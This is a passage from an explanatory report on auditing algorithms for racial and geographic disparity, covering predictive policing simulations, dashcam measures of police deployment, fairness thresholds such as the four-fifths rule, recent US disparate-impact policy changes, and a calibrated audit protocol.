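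| Weight of police-discovered crimes | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 9% |
| 1 | 0% |

Software that uses only burglaries reported by victims is therefore much less prone to this loop than software that also uses drug arrests. The burglary-only forecasts can still be wrong where residents under-report crime. To counter the loop, Ensign and colleagues propose filtering police-discovered crimes so that those from heavily patrolled areas are less likely to enter the data. An auditor with the city's records could look for the loop by checking whether the most-targeted areas' share of police-discovered crimes rose after the department began using the software, while their share of residents' reports did not.

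### Two methods compared in Baltimore

The urn model has only two neighbourhoods, with constant crime rates. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used Baltimore's real crime records to compare PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot mapping, a simpler method that sends police to wherever past crimes are densest.

In each simulated day, the chosen method placed 40 or 400 officers. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting each crime in the same neighbourhood, so three officers together had an 87.5% chance. The researchers added the detected crimes to the next day's data. In half of the settings, they also added a random 40% of all crimes to represent reports from residents. The data covered either all crimes or aggravated assaults only. These options made eight settings, and the researchers ran each one 20 times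 over 300 days.

PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods' average share of officers in five settings, and the smallest gap relative to crime in six. It was therefore usually less unequal than the likely alternative. But its distribution of officers across neighbourhoods grew more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for hot-spot maps based on one month of crime and three for maps based on a year. PredPol might therefore lose its advantage in a longer run.

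Which neighbourhoods PredPol over-policed depended on the crimes in the data. Semsar and colleagues called a neighbourhood over-policed if its share of officers exceeded its share of crime. When the data included all crimes, most of the neighbourhoods that PredPol over-policed most often were white, such as Mount Vernon and Canton, though mostly Black Sandtown-Winchester was also among them. When the data included only aggravated assaults, PredPol over-policed Downtown most often, and the rest of the top ten were Black neighbourhoods. Black neighbourhoods still received more officers on average in most of the simulations.

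The result is a good reason not to assume every city will look like Oakland. It is much weaker evidence that PredPol would have burdened white residents unfairly, because Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a complete list of crimes. If police had recorded a larger proportion of crimes in Black neighbourhoods than in white ones, white neighbourhoods would look over-policed even when patrols matched actual crime. The simulation also leaves out any deterrent effect of patrols and gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate.

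### Where the police actually went

Simulations assume that officers follow the map, but a biased recommendation affects no one if officers ignore it. The PredPol auditors could not check this assumption because almost no department gave them its patrol logs. Researchers can test it with independent data on where officers went.

*Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data* (Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) used 24.8 million images from cameras in New York ride-hailing cars and taxis. A model trained on 9,449 labelled images found police vehicles in 233,596 of the 24.8 million. The main results use the 20.8 million images from October and November 2020, which covered the whole city.

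The model makes mistakes, so they corrected its counts:

share of images with police = share flagged × chance that a flagged image is right + share not flagged × chance that the model missed a vehicle

Suppose the model flags 1.2% of an area's images, and police vehicles appear in 80% of the flagged images and 0.4% of the rest. The corrected share of images showing a police vehicle is then 0.96% + 0.40%, or about 1.36%. The correction works only if the model is equally reliable everywhere, and tests found no significant difference in reliability by an area's racial makeup or income. Franchi and colleagues then calculated each racial group's exposure rate from block-group populations.

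In residential zones, Black and Hispanic residents lived with 1.08 times the city's average police presence, white residents with 0.95 times and Asian residents with 0.81 times. The poorest quarter of areas had 1.19 times the average and the richest quarter had 0.91 times. The pattern changed outside residential zones because police were also common in wealthy commercial districts. The gap between the highest and lowest racial groups was 34% in residential zones and 19% across all zones. The neighbourhood with the most police, Gramercy, contains a police training centre.

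The cameras could not identify officers on foot or unmarked cars, and drivers may have avoided places where police gathered, such as protests. The study also measures deployment without attributing it to any algorithm. To test whether software influenced deployment, an auditor would need its daily recommendations. The auditor could then compare police presence in the same place on days when the software recommended that place and days when it did not.

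### Would a different algorithm have done better?

An agency may not be able to return to its old practice, so it may be more useful to compare its algorithm with a better one. This comparison also matters legally, because US law can fault an organisation for refusing an alternative that serves its goals as well with less disparate impact. Definitions of such an alternative vary. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a model with equal overall performance and less disparate impact. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires a model to be at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. Under either definition, a patrol model that cut the exposure ratio from 1.5 to 1.0 would not qualify if its accuracy fell at all.

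A firm could search for alternatives forever, since the next model might always be fairer. The 2025 paper therefore offers a procedure for showing that a firm has searched enough. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) cites an argument that the firm should do the searching, rather than the person suing it, because many models can perform about equally well. Outside auditors rarely have the training data, but they can run experiments on an algorithm that a vendor has published.

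PredPol's founders did this themselves in Indianapolis. Mohler, Raje and colleagues (2018), in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, trained a model on crimes from 2012 and had it pick 50 squares, each 300 metres wide, for every day of 2013. The ordinary version gave Black and Hispanic residents far more patrols per person than white residents. The alternative version chose its settings to maximise:

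fit to past crimes − χ × sum of the squared differences between groups' patrols per resident

A larger χ makes patrols more equal but less accurate. With a high value, patrols per resident became nearly equal for robbery and car theft, but were 20% to 35% higher for Black and Hispanic residents for assault and burglary. Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of crimes in the chosen squares divided by the squares' share of the city's area. The ordinary version scored 30% to 250% higher than the fairer one, depending on the crime, but the fairer one still scored at least six times as high as random patrols.

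How to interpret the fairer model's loss of accuracy depends on whether the crime records are biased. If biased enforcement inflated recorded crime in minority areas, part of the loss is not real, because the test measures how well a model matches biased data. But if people there really are victims more often, the fairer model takes patrols away from them. Mohler and colleagues did not try to establish which was true in Indianapolis.

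Another approach is to remove inputs that are closely correlated with race. Einarsson and colleagues, two of whom worked for SoundThinking, tried this on the company's ResourceRouter software in four police agencies. They most often removed the poverty rate, the share of rented homes and median income. Accuracy did not change significantly. But the remaining inputs, such as past crimes, may direct officers to the same places. Comparing patrols per resident under the old and new models would show whether the disparity shrank.

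Property tax can be made fairer without making it less accurate. US counties estimate what each home is worth and tax it in proportion, often from little information, so their estimates drift towards the local average. Suppose a county values a $100,000 home at $150,000 and a $300,000 home at $250,000. With a 1% tax, the owner of the cheaper home pays 1.5% of its true value and the other owner pays 0.83%. If better data moved the estimates to $120,000 and $280,000, the owners would pay 1.2% and 0.93%, so the estimates would be more accurate and the tax fairer.

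Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, tested this with 26 million home sales from 2018 to 2023. For each of 1,619 counties they trained one model on the county's existing valuations and the date of sale, and a second that also used American Community Survey (ACS) data for the block group, such as income and education but not race. Adding the ACS data significantly changed the results in 238 counties. Both accuracy and fairness improved in 229 of these, while in the remaining nine one improved and the other got worse. On average, valuations fell in block groups that were more than about 30% Black, which would lower their residents' taxes.

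In the remaining 85% of counties, the census data made no significant difference. Smith and colleagues also left out the 17 states that cap annual increases in valuations, and their sales data came from a broker whose records do not represent all sales. They warn that better accuracy does not guarantee fairness. When owners appeal, for example, officials mostly correct valuations that are too high, and in Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth.

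The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they define fairness differently. If valuations were perfectly accurate, every home would be taxed at the same rate, which is fair by Smith and colleagues' definition. If crime forecasts were perfectly accurate, places with more crime would still get more patrols per resident. Where crime differs between groups' neighbourhoods, equal patrols per resident therefore require a less accurate forecast.

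## How large must a disparity be before it counts?

Almost no system gives two groups exactly the same result, so an auditor who finds a gap has to decide whether it is large enough to matter. Regulators, courts and journalists have used different rules to decide this, so a gap that counts under one may not count under another.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known cut-off comes from hiring guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). The agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, their term for disparate impact, if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. For example, if an employer hires 50% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.6, which is below the 0.8 cut-off.

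The choice of 0.8 has no known statistical basis. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced the rule to California guidance from 1972 and found no official reason for the number. By one account, the drafters wanted a significance test but knew that the staff enforcing the guidelines could not run one, and 80% was a compromise between those who wanted 70% and those who wanted 90%. Federal regulators used the rule to decide which cases deserved attention. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces job discrimination law, faced up to 80,000 investigations a year. The official questions and answers on the guidelines described the figure as a rule of thumb, "not intended as a legal definition".

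The four-fifths rule works badly in small samples. Suppose a city offers housing aid to people from two groups, with 20 applicants in each, and everyone has a 50% chance of getting it. The lower group's rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher group's 46% of the time, even though the process is fair. With 500 applicants in each group, that happens less than one time in 1,000. Under the guidelines' exceptions, a gap that exceeds the four-fifths threshold may not count if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant.

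The rule also assumes that selection is good for the person selected. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, an earlier version of the same paper, point out that the ratio changes if the auditor counts the opposite outcome. If inspectors fine 10% of landlords in one area and 5% in another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.5, which fails the rule, but the ratio of the rates at which landlords escape a fine is about 0.95, which passes. An auditor of a burden such as fines or patrols should use the rate of the burden and divide the lower rate by the higher.

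When applied to allocations by area, the rule also lets an agency pass without narrowing the gap. In Marston, one of the invented towns with the same residents as Linden, group B's exposure rate is 0.77 times group A's, so the town fails. If it sent 30 more visits to every neighbourhood, the ratio would rise to 0.81 and Marston would pass with the same gap in visits.

### How a hiring rule became a general measure

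Computer scientists turned the four-fifths rule into a formula that they called "disparate impact". Watkins and colleagues argue that each step dropped something important. The formula applied to any yes-or-no decision rather than just hiring, and it compared two groups instead of several. It also compared against the majority group instead of the group with the highest rate, which matters when a minority does best. Suppose a programme accepts 50% of the majority, 70% of one minority and 45% of another. The second minority's rate passes under the formula because it is 0.9 times the majority's, but fails under the original rule because it is only 0.64 times the highest rate.

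Software then spread the formula. By February 2022 users had downloaded the fairness toolkits in Watkins and colleagues' survey at least 600,000 times, and most of the toolkits suggested the 80% cut-off. Aequitas passes a model if each group's rate is between 0.8 and 1.25 times that of the reference group, and it applies the same range to other measures, such as false positive rates. Microsoft's toolkit, Fairlearn, suggests no cut-off, but Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who noticed this and borrowed 80% from IBM's toolkit.

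Their criticism is strongest against treating the result as a legal finding. Fair lending regulations do not use the four-fifths rule to establish disparate impact, and a Justice Department manual on discrimination in federally funded programmes warned that the rule does not suit every kind of disparity. The criticism leaves open whether auditors could use 0.8 as a convenient threshold for further investigation, as regulators first did. Reporting that a city "passed" because its ratio is 0.81 goes far beyond that use.

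### Significance tests and fixed gaps

According to Watkins and Chen, courts give more weight to statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule. They cite a case in which a federal court held that satisfying the rule was not enough to defeat a claim. The usual tests, the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test, can disagree. If 4 of 20 people in one group and 10 of 20 in another get aid, the chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.047 and Fisher's test gives 0.096, so only the first result is significant at the 5% level.

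The Markup's internet audit used a third rule, a fixed gap of five percentage points. The table applies all three rules to invented cases in which two groups of equal size apply for aid.

| Applicants in each group | Share who get aid, groups A and B | Ratio below 0.8? | Gap of five points or more? | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% and 50% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 200 | 60% and 66% | No | Yes | No |
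| 10,000 | 91% and 94% | No | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 2% and 4% | Yes | No | Yes |

No two rules agree in every case. If the auditor counted refusals instead of awards, the four-fifths result would reverse in each of the last two rows, because the refusal rates are 9% and 6% in one and 98% and 96% in the other. The results of the five-point gap and the significance test would not change.

The ratio and the gap measure how large a disparity is, while a significance test checks whether chance could easily have produced it. A trivial disparity can therefore be statistically significant, and a serious one can fail the test if the audit covers few cities.

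A real disparity can be too small to count under several rules. Under Allegheny County's new method of prioritising homeless people, the ratio of Black to white enrolment rates was 0.84 and the gap was 3.8 points, so the disparity would not count under either the four-fifths rule or the five-point rule. Yet if Black clients had enrolled at the white rate, about a fifth more of them would have enrolled than actually did. An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by stating in advance what size of gap would matter to residents.

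### What a court would ask

A large disparity is not unlawful in itself. Watkins and Chen describe a longer process, which in outline has three parts:

1. **Disparity.** The person bringing the case shows a disparity, using a suitable comparison population and statistical test, and links it to a particular policy.
2. **Justification.** The organisation can defend the policy by showing that it serves a legitimate purpose. In hiring, for example, the requirement must have a real connection to the employer's goals for the job.
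3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** A policy with a good purpose may still fail if another one would serve that purpose with less disparity.

Suppose a fire department's software assigns twice as many inspections per building to mostly Black areas as to other areas, and owners there pay most of the fines. The department could justify this disparity in inspection rates by showing that inspectors find twice as many dangerous faults in those areas. A resident could reply that another model finds just as many faults with a smaller disparity. An audit that compares inspections only with population measures the disparity, while one that compares them with need also provides evidence on whether it is justified.

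The choice of comparison population can decide a case. Watkins and Chen note that some claims failed because the population was too broad. The PredPol auditors guarded against this by using sheriffs' patrol maps instead of whole counties.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

For public services, the main federal law is Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, such as a police department with a federal grant. The Supreme Court has held that the statute itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. Federal agencies' regulations went further, and the Justice Department's rules prohibited methods of administration that "have the effect of subjecting individuals to discrimination". In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Court held that private individuals could not sue to enforce those rules,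 so only the federal government could use them.

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Trump ordered all agencies to give its enforcement low priority and told the Attorney General to begin repealing the Title VI rules that provided for it.

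In the order, Trump described disparate-impact liability as a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination when outcomes differ in certain circumstances. That overstates the test Watkins and Chen describe, since an organisation can still justify a disparity. His argument about incentives is stronger, because an organisation that wants to avoid a lawsuit may adjust its decisions by race until the numbers look acceptable. Watkins and colleagues had a related worry about fairness toolkits, many of which offer a technique that alters the data until the ratio passes.

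The Department of Justice (2025) changed its Title VI rules on 10 December, with immediate effect and no prior public comment. It deleted the general ban on methods with a discriminatory effect. It also deleted the words "or effect" from the rule on where recipients of federal money may site facilities, so only a discriminatory purpose now counts there. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) made a matching change to its rules in June 2026.

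The Justice Department argued that the old rules went beyond the statute and pushed recipients towards racial balancing. In response to the objection that unequal effects can help uncover hidden intentional discrimination, it said that investigators and private litigants can still use such data as evidence of intent. It also kept a rule that recipients should have data available on the race and ethnicity of the people their programmes serve. An audit can therefore still matter in a federal case, but a gap just above some cut-off would be weak evidence of intent, while a very large gap that no legitimate factor explains would be much stronger.

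The change probably removed few cases, but it also removed the main federal rule that allowed an agency to act on an unintended disparity in policing. The department called its enforcement since 2001 "minimal and sporadic". It had just over 100 active Title VI investigations and reviews of all kinds between the 2020 and 2024 financial years, compared with about 5,900 grants and other awards in 2023 alone.

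The guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule are now also being challenged. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the federal government, concluded that the EEOC's reading of employment law, including the guidelines, was unconstitutional. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*, the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), advised that employers could still face disparate-impact claims because the opinion does not have the force of law. The EEOC planned to rescind parts of the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. The National Law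 Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, with effect from January 2027, and that the change would not bind other agencies.

Some states still prohibit disparate impact by public bodies. The Illinois Civil Rights Act of 2003 bars state and local government from using methods that have the effect of discriminating by race, in almost the same words that the Justice Department deleted, and it lets people sue. Two of PredPol's clients, Elgin and Niles, are in Illinois, so residents there could bring a claim that Title VI does not allow. Such laws may face a federal challenge, because Trump's order also told the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides them or whether they have constitutional defects. For now, an auditor should check state law before telling residents that a disparity has no legal consequence.

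### Why a fair system does not score zero

None of the cut-offs above accounts for a city's geography. Jafta and colleagues argue that for decisions about people in places, no single cut-off can be right everywhere. They instead propose a standard procedure built on the *B-Fair* measure of disparity between similar people.

A pair of similar people counts against the system only if the one living in the area with the larger share of the protected group got the bad outcome and the other did not. The pair then adds the difference between the two areas' shares:

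score = Σ (similarity of the pair × difference in protected share, if the pair counts) ÷ Σ (similarity of the pair)

Even a fair system produces some of these pairs by chance, and pairs that go the other way do not cancel them out. Suppose everyone in a segregated city has the same 20% chance of a bad outcome, and every pair lives in areas whose protected shares differ by 50 percentage points. The chance that a pair counts is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, so the expected score is 0.5 × 0.16, or 0.08. In a more mixed city where the difference is 10 points, the expected score would be 0.016.

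If a regulator set a national cut-off of 0.05, the fair system in the segregated city would fail. In the mixed city, a system that gave a bad outcome to 50% of people in the areas with more protected residents and 20% of similar people elsewhere would pass, because its expected score would be only 0.04 (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8).

### Six steps

Jafta and colleagues' protocol replaces the fixed cut-off with a comparison against a fair version of the same city:

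1. **Declare who is comparable.** The regulator, with experts and affected residents, chooses the characteristics that may legitimately influence the decision, such as income for a loan. The auditor then removes the part of each characteristic that depends on location. The regulator must say so at this stage if location should count, as it should for flood insurance.
2. **Declare the fair world.** The regulator decides how much outcomes may vary across the map in a fair system. This fair-world model lets outcomes depend on the chosen characteristics and on a smooth surface over the city.
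3. **Map the population without looking at the outcomes.** The auditor estimates the protected group's share at each location and the effect of location on people's characteristics.
4. **Calculate the disparity with its uncertainty.** The auditor repeats the calculation many times with different plausible maps, then uses a low value from the results (the 5th percentile), so that an uncertain disparity is less likely to count.
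5. **Calibrate on the audited city.** The auditor fits the fair-world model to the city, uses it to generate 499 sets of artificial outcomes, and calculates the score for each. The p-value then follows as in a permutation test.
6. **Report the basis of the verdict.** The report includes the choices from the first two steps, the scores that a fair system would produce, and the limits of the conclusion.

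Step 2 matters most. A model that allows no variation between areas flags harmless clusters, while one that allows any pattern hides the disparity the audit is meant to detect.

### What happened in simulated cities

Nobody knows for certain which real systems are fair, so Jafta and colleagues tested the protocol on artificial cities of 800 people each. They made the outcomes fair in some and unfair in others, and in both kinds they added geographic clustering unrelated to the protected group. For comparison, they used a borrowed cut-off, which they set so that only 5% of fair cities without such clustering would exceed it.

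They ran one version of the audit with the true population map and characteristics, which no real auditor has, and a realistic version that had to estimate them:

| Audit | Cut-off | Fair cities wrongly flagged | Unfair cities caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| True map and characteristics | Borrowed | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| True map and characteristics | Calibrated on each city | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Estimated map and characteristics | Borrowed | 9.2% | 27.4% |
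| Estimated map and characteristics | Calibrated on each city | 3.4% | 22.4% |

Calibration brought the false alarm rate close to the intended 5% but also reduced detections. The borrowed cut-off failed because harmless clusters sometimes overlapped by chance with the areas where the protected group lived. This raised the average expected score of a fair city only slightly, from 0.0424 to 0.0439, but made those scores vary much more from city to city. Larger samples helped only a little. With the true map, the borrowed cut-off wrongly flagged 25.0% of fair cities with 400 people and 17.8% of those with 1,600.

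The realistic audit missed more than three quarters of the unfair cities, so passing it is weak evidence that a city is fair. If half of all cities were unfair in the way the researchers simulated, 45% of the cities that passed would be unfair. A flag would be much more informative, since 87% of flagged cities would be unfair. But if one city in ten were unfair, only 42% of flagged cities would be.

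Some of the missed detections came from estimating the population map from only 800 individual records, which blurred the differences between areas. An auditor with good census counts might do better than 22.4%, though those counts also contain errors.

### Two cities and one number

Jafta and colleagues picked two of their simulated cities to show how a single cut-off can get both wrong.

| | City A | City B |
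|---|---|---|
| Truth | Fair | Unfair |
| Score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Average score of a fair system in this city | 0.0455 | 0.0363 |
| City's own cut-off | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| p-value | 0.31 | 0.018 |
| Verdict with the borrowed cut-off of 0.0441 | Flagged | Not flagged |
| Verdict with the protocol | Not flagged | Flagged |

City A has the higher score, but a fair system there would often score as high. Only 8 of the 499 artificial fair versions of City B reached that city's actual score. Changing the borrowed cut-off would not help, because any cut-off low enough to flag City B would also flag City A, which is fair.

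The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens. The error rates across 500 cities of each kind are better evidence that the problem is common when harmless clustering is present. Without such clustering, the borrowed cut-off worked as intended, so whether it fails depends on how closely the audited city resembles the cities it was derived from.

The lesson applies only partly to simpler measures. An exposure ratio averages about 1.0 in a fair city, so it lacks the problem of a high starting score, but its chance variation still depends on the map. Suppose artificial fair versions of a highly segregated city produce exposure ratios between 0.8 and 1.3, while those of a mixed city stay between 0.95 and 1.05. A ratio of 1.2 would then be within the range expected by chance in the segregated city but strong evidence of a disparity in the mixed one.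 Jafta and colleagues say that their protocol does not depend on the choice of measure, so an auditor of patrols or repairs could make this comparison with exposure ratios.

### Who decides what is legitimate?

The protocol's verdict depends on what the regulator declares to be fair. The smooth surface in step 2 consists of bumps on a grid, and a finer grid allows outcomes to vary over shorter distances. Jafta and colleagues tried five grids with the true map and characteristics. The spacing in this table assumes a square city 10 kilometres across:

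| Grid | Distance between bumps | Fair cities wrongly flagged | Unfair cities caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 10 km | 10.4% | 55.0% |
| 3 × 3 | 5 km | 4.4% | 46.6% |
| 4 × 4 | 3.3 km | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 × 5 | 2.5 km | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| 6 × 6 | 2 km | 0.6% | 11.0% |

Moving from the 3 × 3 grid to the 5 × 5 grid cut detections by more than two thirds because the finer surface absorbed more of the real disparity, but it did not make the audit much more reliable for fair cities. Jafta and colleagues say that a finer surface could have removed City B's flag.

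More data can show that a declaration is too simple, but not which grid is right, because a legitimate pattern and a discriminatory one can look identical on the map. For example, with the 3 × 3 grid, false alarms rose from 5.0% in cities of 400 people to 10.2% in cities of 1,600, because small differences between the surface and the true pattern became detectable in the larger samples.

The researchers want regulators to set the grid before anyone examines the outcomes, for example in a time-stamped plan, and to publish the verdicts under a coarser and a finer grid as well. Setting the grid in advance stops an auditor from choosing one to get a particular result, but it is less effective against a city agency that already knows roughly where its services go and lobbies for a fine grid. Publishing the verdicts under the other grids is a better defence, because residents can see whether the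 city was cleared only by the most permissive definition of fairness.

The evidence for the protocol also comes only from simulations. The researchers tested the realistic version with one city size, one strength of unfairness and one pattern of harmless clustering, which they deliberately made hard to distinguish from discrimination. In their unfair cities, disadvantage depended on a person's neighbourhood rather than their own race, so the results do not show whether the audit would detect a system that treated neighbours of different races differently. The measure also excludes disadvantages that do not follow where the protected group lives, such as poor service in a remote district with an average racial make-up, so an auditor would have to look for those separately.
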